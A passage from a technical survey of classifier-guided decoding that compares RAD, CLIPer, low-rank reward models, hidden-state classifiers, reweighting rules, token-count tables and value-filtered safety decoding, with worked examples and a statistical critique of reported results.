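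RAD needs only the base model's logits for the top 20 tokens, but it works best when the scorer and the base model use the same tokenizer. At a steering strength of 100, RAD cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25) to 0.5 per cent. With LLaMA 7B and the same scorer, the rate fell only from 21 to 7 per cent. Deng and Raffel suspect that LLaMA's different tokenizer distorted the scores, and recommend a scorer from the base model's family.

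Later results support this advice. *ARM* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) ran RAD on LLaMA-2 7B with a TinyLlama scorer, which uses the same tokens as LLaMA-2, and measured a toxic rate of 0.4 per cent at the same strength. But TinyLlama is about nine times the size of GPT-2 Small, and the base model was also different, so the shared tokens may not explain the whole improvement.

RAD cannot choose a token outside the top 20, but this seems to matter little. When Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large towards positive continuations of negative prompts, 20 candidates with a strength of 60 gave 53 per cent positive continuations and 50 candidates with a strength of 30 gave 52 per cent, both at a perplexity of 25. The limit could matter more for a preference that depends on words the base model rarely uses. Yoshida suggests recording how highly the base model ranked each token that steering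 chose. If the choices nearly always come from the top ten, $k$ can be lower.

### CLIPer's matrix of tokens and classes

Su and colleagues' classifier, CLIPer, reads the prefix once and outputs a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every class. After "The sky looks blue", the entry in the row for "because" and the column for "concise" is the predicted probability of a concise answer if "because" comes next. Each row adds up to 1. With 32,000 tokens and six classes, the matrix has 192,000 entries at each position.

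The classifier reads the same prefix as the base model, so the two can run at the same time. RAD can't start scoring until it has the base model's top 20 tokens. CLIPer must use the same vocabulary as the base model, because each row stands for a particular token, but it needs no access to the base model's internals.

Su and colleagues describe the shape of the matrix, how they normalise it and which loss they use, but their method section does not specify the layer that produces it. The simplest possibility is a plain linear layer, which has a separate set of weights for each pair of token and class. If the network's internal vectors have a width of 768, the layer needs

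$$768 \times 32{,}000 \times 6 = 147{,}456{,}000$$

weights. That is about as many as the whole 160-million-parameter language model from which they built the classifier.

A layer of this size would barely slow generation, because its 147 million weights are about 2 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter base model. A program that considers only 20 candidates can also compute just their 20 rows, because normalising a row requires only the six entries in that row.

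The number of classes is a more serious limit. A plain linear layer would grow by about 25 million weights with each new class, reaching 2.5 billion at 100 classes. Su and colleagues list the computation needed to use the classifier as constant however many preferences there are, which is true of the number of passes but not of the layer's size.

### Candidates without a training signal

Each position in a training answer has only one next token, and the loss uses only that token's row of the matrix, out of 32,000. A 300-token answer therefore gives a direct training signal to 300 of the 9.6 million rows. If the answer continues "The sky looks blue because", training corrects the "because" prediction but not the "for" prediction, although steering depends on comparing them.

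The prediction for the token "for" has to come from other answers in which "for" follows a similar prefix. RAD's training data have the same gap, but its scorer reads the candidate as input, so it can apply what the whole network has learned about that word. In a plain vocabulary-wide layer, each token has its own output weights, and the loss changes them only when that token comes next in the text. The weights for a very rare token may stay close to their random starting values, which makes its score little better than noise. It therefore makes sense to consider only the base model's most likely tokens, such as the top 20, even when scoring the whole vocabulary takes no extra compute, because those tokens also appear most often in its rollouts.

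A scorer that is itself a language model gets a training signal for every possible next token, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. Xu and colleagues' *GenARM* uses this kind of reward model, and *UniARM* (2026) still builds on it. However, the signal for an absent token shows only that the text did not contain it, not that it would have led to a worse answer.

Two earlier methods, GeDi and DExperts, also score the whole vocabulary. They steer by comparing language models trained on desirable and undesirable text. In Deng and Raffel's toxicity tests, GeDi had a toxic rate of 5.5 per cent at a perplexity of 60, DExperts had 2.1 per cent at 32, and RAD had 0.5 per cent at 14. Troshin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word interferes with learning to recognise the attribute.

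### Low-rank reward models

Troshin and colleagues wanted a scorer that learns to predict the attribute directly, as RAD does, but needs only one pass. Let $h$ be the scorer's final vector for the prefix and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$. The score of $v$ is

$$r(v) = w \cdot h + (W h) \cdot e_v,$$

where training determines the vector $w$ and the matrix $W$. The first term is a baseline that depends only on the prefix, and the second is the amount that this particular token adds or subtracts. In RAD's steering rule, the baseline cancels out because it raises every logit equally. Its purpose is to help training by leaving $W$ to account only for the differences between tokens.

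With a width of 768, $w$ and $W$ together have about 590,000 weights. Six attributes would need 3.5 million, compared with 147 million for the plain layer. The embeddings come from the pretrained model and stay fixed. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so what the scorer learns from "hilarious" also affects its score for "funny". This partly makes up for the missing training signal.

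Troshin and colleagues also added a penalty for tokens that the text does not contain. At each position, they picked one token at random from the vocabulary and penalised the square of its second term. This keeps a token's score close to the baseline unless the training data support a different score. Without the penalty, steering still reduced toxicity, but perplexity was higher. A possible drawback is that the penalty also pulls a rare slur's score towards the baseline.

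They trained the scorer either on the original human labels with Deng and Raffel's loss or by *distillation*, which means training it to reproduce another model's outputs, in this case RAD's score at each position. Both methods used only the tokens in the training texts. A natural extension would be to have RAD also score several of the base model's likely candidates at each position, which would provide targets for tokens that the text does not contain. The extra passes would be needed only during training.

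### What the rank limit rules out

The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. The table's *rank* is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can reproduce all the others. The low-rank model computes each score from a 768-number vector for the prefix and another for the token, so its table has rank at most 768. RAD doesn't have this limit because it passes every candidate through the whole network.

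Troshin and colleagues confirmed the difference with an artificial table whose known entries required a rank of 1,024. RAD fitted them with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the low-rank model's error stayed above 0.0001. But on real toxicity and sentiment data, the tables RAD learned also had ranks below 768, so RAD was not using its extra capacity. When Troshin and colleagues fitted the known entries of the real tables directly, a rank of 768 was enough for an error below 0.000001.

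That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Many prefixes occur in only one training text, so their rows have just one known entry. Copying that entry across the whole row fits it perfectly, and a table made entirely of such rows has rank 1. But such a table gives every candidate the same score, so it is useless for steering. The ranks that RAD learned are better evidence, but they cover only two attributes. Troshin and colleagues leave open whether some patterns of toxicity need a higher rank.

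### Quality and speed against RAD

The main comparison used GPT-2 Large as the base model, GPT-2 Small as the scorer and 10,000 prompts. Each cell gives the toxic rate, then the perplexity.

| Steering strength | RAD | Low-rank, trained on labels | Low-rank, distilled from RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4%, 12.1 | 1.4%, 12.3 | 4.3%, 12.0 |
| 100 | 0.5%, 12.6 | 0.4%, 14.8 | 1.9%, 12.7 |
| 200 | 0.2%, 15.0 | 0.2%, 25.3 | 0.5%, 15.8 |

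At a strength of 50, the low-rank model trained on labels was almost as good as RAD, but its perplexity rose much faster with stronger steering. The distilled model had about the same perplexity as RAD but a toxic rate roughly three times as high. Troshin and colleagues say it closely follows RAD, which is fair on their main measure, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations. At a strength of 100, that average was 0.160 for the distilled model and 0.149 for RAD. The gap in toxic rate is larger because that rate counts how often the worst continuation scores above 0.5.

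The distilled model did better on sentiment. When each scorer steered 43 to 44 per cent of continuations of negative prompts to a positive tone, perplexity was 15.7 with the distilled model, 17.4 with RAD and 20.1 with the model trained on labels. RAD again did better in toxicity tests on LLaMA-2 7B. At a toxic rate of 1.0 per cent, its perplexity was 22.6, compared with 25.3 for the distilled model. The gap was similar with a 13-billion-parameter base model. Like Deng and Raffel's own tests, these tests used continuations too short to test long-range prediction.

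For each generated token, RAD makes one pass per candidate, or $k$ in total, while the low-rank model makes a single pass and adds only a few dot products for each extra candidate. When TinyLlama steers LLaMA-2 7B, the total arithmetic is an estimated 1.16 times the base model's own with one pass and 4.1 times with 20. Actual running times depend on the hardware, which can process several candidates in parallel. Rashid and colleagues' FaRMA also scores every possible next token in one pass, regardless of $k$.

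### Reading the base model's internal states

A separate scorer has to process the prefix from scratch, even though the base model has already done so. Yoshida instead trained a classifier on the base model's *hidden states*, the activations that it computes at each layer. The classifier works in three steps:

1. At each position, it joins the hidden states from all layers and compresses them into a shorter vector.
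2. A small transformer reads these vectors up to the current position and produces a summary of the prefix.
3. A small feed-forward network combines the summary with a candidate's embedding and predicts the class.

The transformer runs once per position, and only the feed-forward network runs for each of 100 candidates. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 runs of the transformer and 30,000 of the much smaller feed-forward network. Combining the summary and the embedding in a non-linear network also avoids the rank limit, but this may not help much in practice, since a non-linear layer performed about as well as the linear one when Troshin and colleagues tried it in their own model.

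Yoshida tested this design on length, using a translation model and a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The classifier predicted how many tokens remained, and its predictions guided a beam search, which extends several promising partial texts at once. For a required length, the guided search usually found a more probable text than an ordinary beam search. Its texts also tended to end with a complete sentence, while the ordinary search often stopped mid-sentence. This is good evidence that hidden states help to predict how a text will end. But length is easy to label automatically, so Yoshida could train on hundreds of thousands of examples. That many would be hard to collect for a preference such as playfulness.

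The design requires access to the base model's internals, which rules out models available only through an API that returns text or probabilities. It also ties the classifier to one base model, because another model's hidden states represent information differently. A separate scorer can in principle work with any base model that uses the same tokens. As with the other designs, training covers only the next tokens that actually occur in the training text.

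Yoshida also built a heavier version for LLaMA-7B, trained on only 500 labelled answers. Two classifiers shared the first 29 of LLaMA's 32 layers, and each had its own fine-tuned version of the last three. Because of this sharing, the stored activations took only 1.19 times as much memory as the base model's alone. But these classifiers read each candidate token as input, so every candidate had to pass through all 32 layers. With 100 candidates for each of five partial answers, that meant processing 500 tokens at every step. The system wrote about one token per second, or five minutes for a 300-token answer, which Yoshida considers far too slow for practical use. The lighter version avoids this computation because a candidate enters only at the final small network.

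For most projects, a low-rank head on a small model from the base model's family is a reasonable default. It needs no access to the base model's internals, and comparing it with RAD on a few hundred prompts would show how much quality is lost by scoring in a single pass. When the base model is hundreds of times larger than the scorer, RAD is the better choice, because its 20 passes add only a few per cent to the total compute.

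## Reweighting the next token by the classifier's score

Steering with a prefix classifier adds one multiplication to ordinary decoding. To choose each token, the program goes through five steps:

1. The base model reads the prompt and the prefix and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The program keeps the most likely candidates. Yang and Klein keep 200.
3. For each candidate, the classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will belong to the desired class if that candidate comes next.
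4. The program raises this probability to a power $\alpha$, the *steering strength*, and multiplies the base model's probability by the result.
5. It rescales the products so that they add up to 1, draws a token and adds it to the prefix.

The loop stops once it generates the end-of-answer token. The classifier's score reweights this token like any other candidate, so steering towards "concise" can also work by ending the answer sooner.

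Here is one step with three candidates, at strengths of 1 and 0.5.

| Candidate | Base model | Class probability | Product, $\alpha = 1$ | Rescaled | Product, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.447 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.063 | 0.09 |

A strength of 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, while a strength of 2 raises A to 0.81 and cuts C to 0.005.

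### Why a strength of 1 is special

The steering rule came from Bayes' rule for a single token, but users care about whole answers. At a strength of 1, an exact classifier gets both right. Write $h$ for the probability that the base model's finished answer will belong to the class, given the text so far. With its denominator included, the rule is

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) = P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{h(y_{\le t})}{h(y_{<t})}.$$

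*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) describes the fraction as a control signal, because it measures how much the latest token changes the chance of success. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the same formula for text that must follow a grammar.

Multiplying the formula over all $T$ tokens of an answer makes almost everything cancel. The numerator at one token is the denominator at the next, which leaves

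$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{h(y_{\le t})}{h(y_{<t})} = P(y)\,\frac{h(y)}{h(\text{empty prefix})}.$$

For a finished answer, $h(y)$ is 1 if the answer belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. For the empty prefix, $h$ is the base model's probability $P(c)$ of writing an answer in the class. Each answer in the class therefore has probability $P(y)/P(c)$ and every other answer has probability 0, which is the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being in the class. If the label of a finished answer is a probability, as in Weng and colleagues' method, the same cancellation weights each answer by that probability.

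At other strengths, the program divides the products at each step by

$$Z_t = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\, h(y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, this sum equals $h(y_{<t})$, because the current value is the average of the next values. For the cancellation to hold at other strengths, the sum would have to equal $h(y_{<t})^{\alpha}$, which it generally does not.

In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the result must contain exactly one 1. The valid results are 001, 010 and 100, so each should appear a third of the time. The chance of success is 1/4 if the first digit is 1, since both remaining digits must then be 0, and 1/2 if the first digit is 0. Applying the steering rule at several strengths gives the following probabilities.

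| Method | 001 | 010 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only digits that make success impossible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Strength 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Strength 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first row is the limit as the strength approaches 0. Every method in the table produces only valid results, because an exact classifier gives a probability of 0 to any digit that makes success impossible. The strength changes only how often each valid result appears. At a low strength, sampling too often picks openings that rarely lead to success and is then forced into the few endings that work. In prose, that could mean a long-winded opening with an abrupt ending.

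Su and colleagues start with a formula for whole answers, $P(y)\,p(c \mid y)^{\alpha}$, and then apply it token by token. For a yes/no label, the whole-answer formula gives the same distribution at every positive strength $\alpha$, since $1^{\alpha} = 1$ and $0^{\alpha} = 0$. With an exact classifier, any effect of changing $\alpha$ would therefore come from terms that fail to cancel in the token-by-token version.

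Lowering a model's temperature has a similar side effect. It raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this generally differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to that power, again because the normaliser depends on the prefix. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), applying the power to whole answers favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, whereas applying it to each token favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

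The best reason to use a strength other than 1 is that real classifiers are not exact. If a classifier's log-probabilities differ between candidates by only half as much as they should, a strength of 2 corrects the error. If the differences are too large, a strength below 1 helps.

### Multiplying by the exponential of the value

Mudgal and colleagues use a different factor, $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value after the candidate token and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. They derive it from an explicit trade-off. At each step, choose the next-token distribution $\pi$ that maximises

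$$\lambda\Big(\sum_v \pi(v)\,V(y_{<t}, v) - V(y_{<t})\Big) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{base model}).$$

The first term rewards an increase in the expected final score, and the second penalises departures from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the best choice is unique:

$$\pi^{*}(v) \propto P(v \mid y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(y_{<t}, v)}.$$

To see why, let $Z$ be the sum of $P(v \mid y_{<t})\,e^{\lambda V(y_{<t}, v)}$ over all tokens $v$. The objective then equals $\log Z - \lambda V(y_{<t}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

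For a yes/no score, the value is the class probability, so the two rules can use the same classifier. The rules give these results for candidates A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |

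The power rule changes the odds between two candidate tokens according to the ratio of their class probabilities, while the exponential rule uses the difference. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the power rule at $\alpha = 1$ doubles the first candidate's odds against the second, and the exponential rule at $\lambda = 3$ multiplies them by 1.35. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the exponential rule again multiplies the odds by 1.35, but the power rule multiplies them by only 1.13. The power rule is therefore better at steering towards rare classes, where all the probabilities are small. The exponential rule also works with scores that are not probabilities, including negative ones.

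The theorem covers one step at a time, which Mudgal and colleagues note is more restrictive than optimising whole answers. For whole answers, the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence gives each answer $y$ with score $r(y)$ a probability proportional to $P(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$. Producing that distribution token by token requires the factor $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, the average of the exponentiated score, instead of $e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[r]}$, the exponential of the average score.

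*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the difference matters. The left branch always scores 0.1. The right branch scores 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As $\lambda$ grows, the exponential of the average always ends up favouring the left branch, although only the right branch can score 1. With $\lambda = 10$ and equally likely branches, this weighting chooses left 62 per cent of the time. The whole-answer factor is 2.7 for the left branch and about 1,100 for the right, so weighting by that factor chooses right 99.8 per cent of the time. Steering continues after that choice and nearly always reaches the ending that scores 1.

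This also determines how steering should rank a prefix with a high average score against one with a high best score. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$ is close to the average score when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the best reachable score as $\lambda$ grows, so stronger steering should give more weight to a rare excellent ending.

For a yes/no score, the correct factor needs only the class probability $p$:

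$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}] = (1-p) + p\,e^{\lambda} = 1 + (e^{\lambda} - 1)\,p.$$

With an exact classifier, this factor multiplies the odds that the whole answer belongs to the class by $e^{\lambda}$. In the example with candidates A, B and C, $\lambda = 2$ raises the chance of success from the base model's 0.57 to 0.91. As $\lambda$ grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the rule approaches the power rule at a strength of 1. For gentle steering, this factor is better than lowering $\alpha$ because it keeps whole answers in the right proportions. It works with any classifier that outputs a probability, including Su and colleagues'.

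Zhou and colleagues came close to directly comparing the two rules. They steered 8-billion-parameter Llama models on maths problems, using a 1-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the solution will be correct. They set $\lambda$ to 10, and since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, their rule was almost identical to the power rule at a strength of 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the KL divergence from the base model in brackets.

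| Problems and base model | Unsteered | Exponential of the average | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.4) | 78.4 (2.7) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.4) | 85.1 (3.7) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.3) | 27.1 (7.1) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.7) |

The two steered versions differ little in accuracy, and each accuracy on the 500 MATH problems has a standard error of about 2 points. But in all four rows, Q♯ had a third to a half of the other version's KL divergence. The choice of factor may not explain all of that difference, because Q♯ also trains with a different loss and on prefixes from its own steered solutions. The same small predictor raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, so small classifiers can be useful with much larger base models.

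### Combining several preferences

To steer towards several classes at once, the program multiplies their factors, each with its own strength:

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}) \prod_k p(c_k \mid y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha_k}.$$

*ECO Decoding* (2025) writes the rule this way for dialogue, where one classifier might control the emotion of a reply and another its purpose. When every strength is 1, the product equals the probability of getting all the classes together only if the classes are *conditionally independent*. For example, among the possible endings of a given prefix, playful endings must be as likely to be concise as other endings.

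Suppose that after either of two candidate tokens, half of the possible endings are concise and half are playful. Playful endings tend to be concise after the first token and long after the second, so 40 per cent of endings are both concise and playful after the first token, compared with 10 per cent after the second. An ending with both attributes is therefore four times as likely after the first token, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 for each token, so steering by that product favours neither. Rescaling would remove the error if the dependence between the attributes changed the joint probability by the same factor after both tokens.

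The assumption concerns the different endings of one prefix, but Su and colleagues' correlation test compares scores across finished answers to many prompts, so it does not check the assumption directly. Their classes are also mutually exclusive, which limits how large the product can be. A predictor trained on the label "both concise and playful" would avoid the assumption, but every combination would then need its own labels.

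Values are easier to combine because the average of a weighted sum of scores is the same weighted sum of the averages, however the scores are related. When Mudgal and colleagues steered towards helpful and harmless replies, the replies became longer, so they added length to the sum with a negative weight. This kept length about the same but lost some of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness. However, in a weighted sum, a very high score on one preference can make up for a low score on another, while a product of probabilities stays low if any of them is near zero.

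### Rhyming couplets in 2021

Yang and Klein's verse experiment showed early on that separately trained predictors could be used together. GPT2-Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line of each couplet. Separate small recurrent networks predicted metre, rhyme and sentence endings. The rhyme and sentence-ending networks also received the number of syllables left, and the rhyme network received the required sound.

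| Method | Success rate | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium alone | 0 | 0.52 | 44 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.44 | 56 |
| Steering with three predictors | 0.44 | 0.44 | 71 |

The predictors in PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues' gradient-based method, take only GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, and Yang and Klein found that they recognised metre and rhyme very poorly. Steering's lead over fine-tuning, 0.44 to 0.21, is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.05 with 154 lines per method. Steered lines were as grammatical as the fine-tuned model's but less grammatical than unsteered ones, and they had the highest perplexity of the four methods. Yang and Klein kept the strength at 1, noting that any other value departs from the Bayesian rule.

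### CLIPer's tests

CLIPer is a more recent and more practical test, since its preferences are ones that users might actually choose. Su and colleagues steered Tulu-7B with their 160-million-parameter classifier on prompts from two public collections, Koala and UltraFeedback. They compared the answers with those of three alternatives:

- Tulu-7B with the preference written into the prompt;
- models fine-tuned for each preference, with their weights merged when a test combined preferences;
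- Tulu-7B without any mention of the preference.

The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the reward model that had labelled the classifier's training data. The table gives CLIPer's win rate in per cent, averaged over the two collections.

| Opponent | Judge | One preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reward model | 53.7 | 50.6 | 52.7 |
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 50.3 | 53.7 |
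| Fine-tuned models | Reward model | 75.0 | 68.1 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned models | GPT-4o-mini | 41.0 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| Plain Tulu-7B | Reward model | 83.0 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Plain Tulu-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 83.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |

Averaged over both judges, CLIPer won 53.0, 50.5 and 53.2 per cent of comparisons against prompting.

The standard error of a win rate $w$ from $n$ comparisons is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. Su and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used, but their percentages are consistent with 50 per collection, as in the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that they followed. With two collections, the tests of six single preferences would cover 600 pairs of answers, and the tests of eight two-preference combinations would cover 800. The three-preference percentages are consistent with a single combination, which would give 100 pairs. For win rates near 50 per cent, the standard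 errors would be about 2.0 points for one preference, 1.8 for two and 5.0 for three. The last could be as low as 2.9 if the judges' verdicts on the three preferences were independent. Using two judges does not reduce these errors much, because both judged the same prompts.

By this calculation, none of CLIPer's leads over prompting is statistically significant. The largest relative to its error is 1.5 standard errors, for one preference. CLIPer's wins over plain Tulu-7B are far too large to be due to chance, as are its wins over fine-tuned models when the reward model does the scoring. When GPT-4o-mini does the scoring, CLIPer loses to fine-tuned models on single preferences by more than four standard errors, which is also far beyond chance. Its loss to them with two preferences is borderline, and its win with three is uncertain.

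Su and colleagues cite the rise from 41.0 to 56.5 per cent as evidence that their method handles combinations of preferences better than merging weights does. That rise is nearly three standard errors even with the larger error estimate. But if the three-preference test used only one combination, it provides little evidence about the others.

Su and colleagues suggest that the judges disagree because the fine-tuned models learned from GPT-4's preferences and so suit GPT-4o-mini. However, the reward model that labelled CLIPer's data also derives from GPT-4's judgements. Another possible cause is that CLIPer learned that reward model's mistakes.

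When the reward model, the judge more favourable to CLIPer, compared Koala answers, CLIPer won 82 to 96 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned models on five preferences, but only 26 per cent on "harsh". A published "harsh" answer about buying a laptop is ordinary shopping advice. Reweighting depends on the base model giving suitable tokens a reasonable probability, and an assistant trained to be polite rarely gives rude tokens that much probability.

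### What CLIPer adds to an instruction

Su and colleagues chose the strength on 200 prompts from another collection, AlpacaEval, by comparing CLIPer with prompting on each single preference.

| Strength | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | 51.6 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| Win rate, reward model | 51.0 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 51.6 |

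They chose 0.8. With 1,200 comparisons per cell, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the data hardly distinguish 0.8 from its neighbours.

In the first column, the strength is 0.05, so a candidate with twice the class probability of another gains only 4 per cent in relative odds, because $2^{0.05} \approx 1.04$. Yet the steered model did about as well as prompting, when it should have behaved almost like plain Tulu-7B and lost heavily. The most likely explanation is that the steered model also had the instruction in its prompt. One of its "PhD level" answers begins "As a PhD student in the field of computer science", which echoes the wording of the instruction.

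If so, most of the 83 per cent win rate over plain Tulu-7B came from the instruction, and the classifier contributed the difference of a few points between CLIPer and prompting. A fairer test would steer the base model with no instruction and use preferences known only from examples.

A small human study gave CLIPer a larger lead. Six PhD students each compared 50 pairs of answers to Koala questions, in random order, and chose the one that was more elementary, playful and concise. CLIPer won 196 of 300 comparisons against prompting, or 65.3 per cent. (The published table lists 43 wins and 17 losses for one student, which add up to 60. The student's 86 per cent win rate implies 7 losses.)

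CLIPer's win rates among the individual students were 48, 50, 56, 62, 86 and 90 per cent. Treating each student as one observation gives a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 46 to 84 per cent. If all 300 judgements were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the lead would be decisive. Two students account for most of the lead, and the other four preferred CLIPer 54 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but a larger group could easily produce a win rate close to 50 per cent.

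Steering strengths do not transfer between systems. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which adjusts a model's toxicity to individual users, tested classifier-guided decoding at strengths from 1,000 to 30,000. At 10,000, steering reduced the distance from the target toxicity by 34 per cent, with a perplexity of 2.6. At 15,000 the reduction was 27 per cent and perplexity was 7.5, and at 30,000 they were 31 per cent and 11.7. Because the text can keep getting worse after the benefit levels off, as it did here, a sweep of strengths should measure text quality as well as the preference. A separate strength for each class is also worth trying, since a classifier can be underconfident about one class and overconfident about another.

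### A table of word counts instead of a classifier

A much simpler method needs no trained classifier. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count how often each token appears in text from the desired class and in text from the other classes. A token's score is the difference between its log-odds in these two sets of text, divided by the standard error of that difference.

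For example, suppose a token appears 60 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 60 times in 200,000 tokens of other text. It is twice as common in the elementary text, so the difference is about $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The standard error is about $\sqrt{1/60 + 1/60} = 0.18$, which gives a score of 3.8. If the token appeared only 6 times in each, the ratio would be the same but the score would drop to 1.2. (The published formula also smooths the counts slightly.)

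At each step, the program takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest classifier scores. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. Looking up the scores takes almost no time.

An and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o to judge whether the text had the requested reading level or politeness. Each test had three classes, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

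| Method | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| Token table | 84.5% | 77.2% |

The very large lead over prompting was measured on Llama models without instruction tuning, which followed prompts poorly. Su and colleagues' instruction-tuned Tulu-7B was much harder to beat. The lead over DExperts on politeness is also uncertain. The percentages for GeDi and DExperts fit samples of just 77 answers, which would make that lead about 1.5 standard errors. For toxicity, the token table and DExperts had nearly equal accuracy, at 78 and 77 per cent.

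Other checks support the claim that the scores themselves steer the output. Randomly reassigning the scores to different tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the "advanced" table when the target was "elementary" cut accuracy from 92 to 10 per cent. Three human annotators identified the intended level 78 per cent of the time for elementary texts, 63 per cent for intermediate and 73 per cent for advanced. The bias also needs tuning. An and colleagues measured only 65 per cent accuracy with a bias of 1.0, and accuracy also fell when they raised the bias above 1.5.

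A token's score is the same in every context, so the table cannot be used to predict how an answer will end. This limitation matters little for reading level and politeness, which depend heavily on vocabulary. "People" and "very" are among the highest-scoring tokens for elementary text, as are "Thanks" and "please" for polite text. The limitation would matter much more for rhyme, or for recognising that "The sky looks blue for" is about to become a list.

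An and colleagues did not compare the table with a trained prefix classifier. Anyone who has labelled answers for a classifier can build such a table from the same data, which makes it a useful baseline. A classifier that can't beat it has probably learned little more than which words are more common in each class.

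## Rejecting low-scoring tokens at a set error rate

Reweighting changes the base model's probabilities at every step, even in answers that would have turned out well without it. That is wasteful for a property most answers already have. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, unsteered answers were safe 76 to 86 per cent of the time, although many of the prompts asked for help with something harmful. Their method, *value-filtered decoding*, leaves the base model alone until the predicted chance of a safe answer drops below a threshold $c$. Each token takes up to five steps:

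1. The base model draws a token from its usual probabilities.
2. A classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe if it continues from that token.
3. If the estimate is at least $c$, the program keeps the token.
4. If not, the program draws 39 more candidates and keeps the first one that passes.
5. If all 40 fail, it falls back on the candidate with the highest estimate.

Redrawing until a token passes is the same as sampling from the base model's distribution with the failing tokens removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The table applies this to the three candidates from the previous section, whose chances of success were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

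| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, or filter with $c = 0.05$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Filter, $c = 0.3$ | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Filter, $c = 0.6$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighting, strength 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

With $c = 0.3$, the filter removes C but keeps A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 3, whereas reweighting changes that ratio to 8 to 3. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no distribution that avoids the failing tokens has a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the filtered one. That divergence is $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the passing tokens. Here it is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$.

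Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use the same threshold but stop the answer instead of redrawing the token.

### What exact values would achieve

Suppose first that the classifier's estimate equals the true value of each prefix. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering then never lowers the chance of a safe answer. A prefix's value is the average of the values of the prefixes that its possible next tokens would produce. If that average is at least $c$, removing the tokens whose values are below $c$ cannot lower it, and the same argument applies at every later step.

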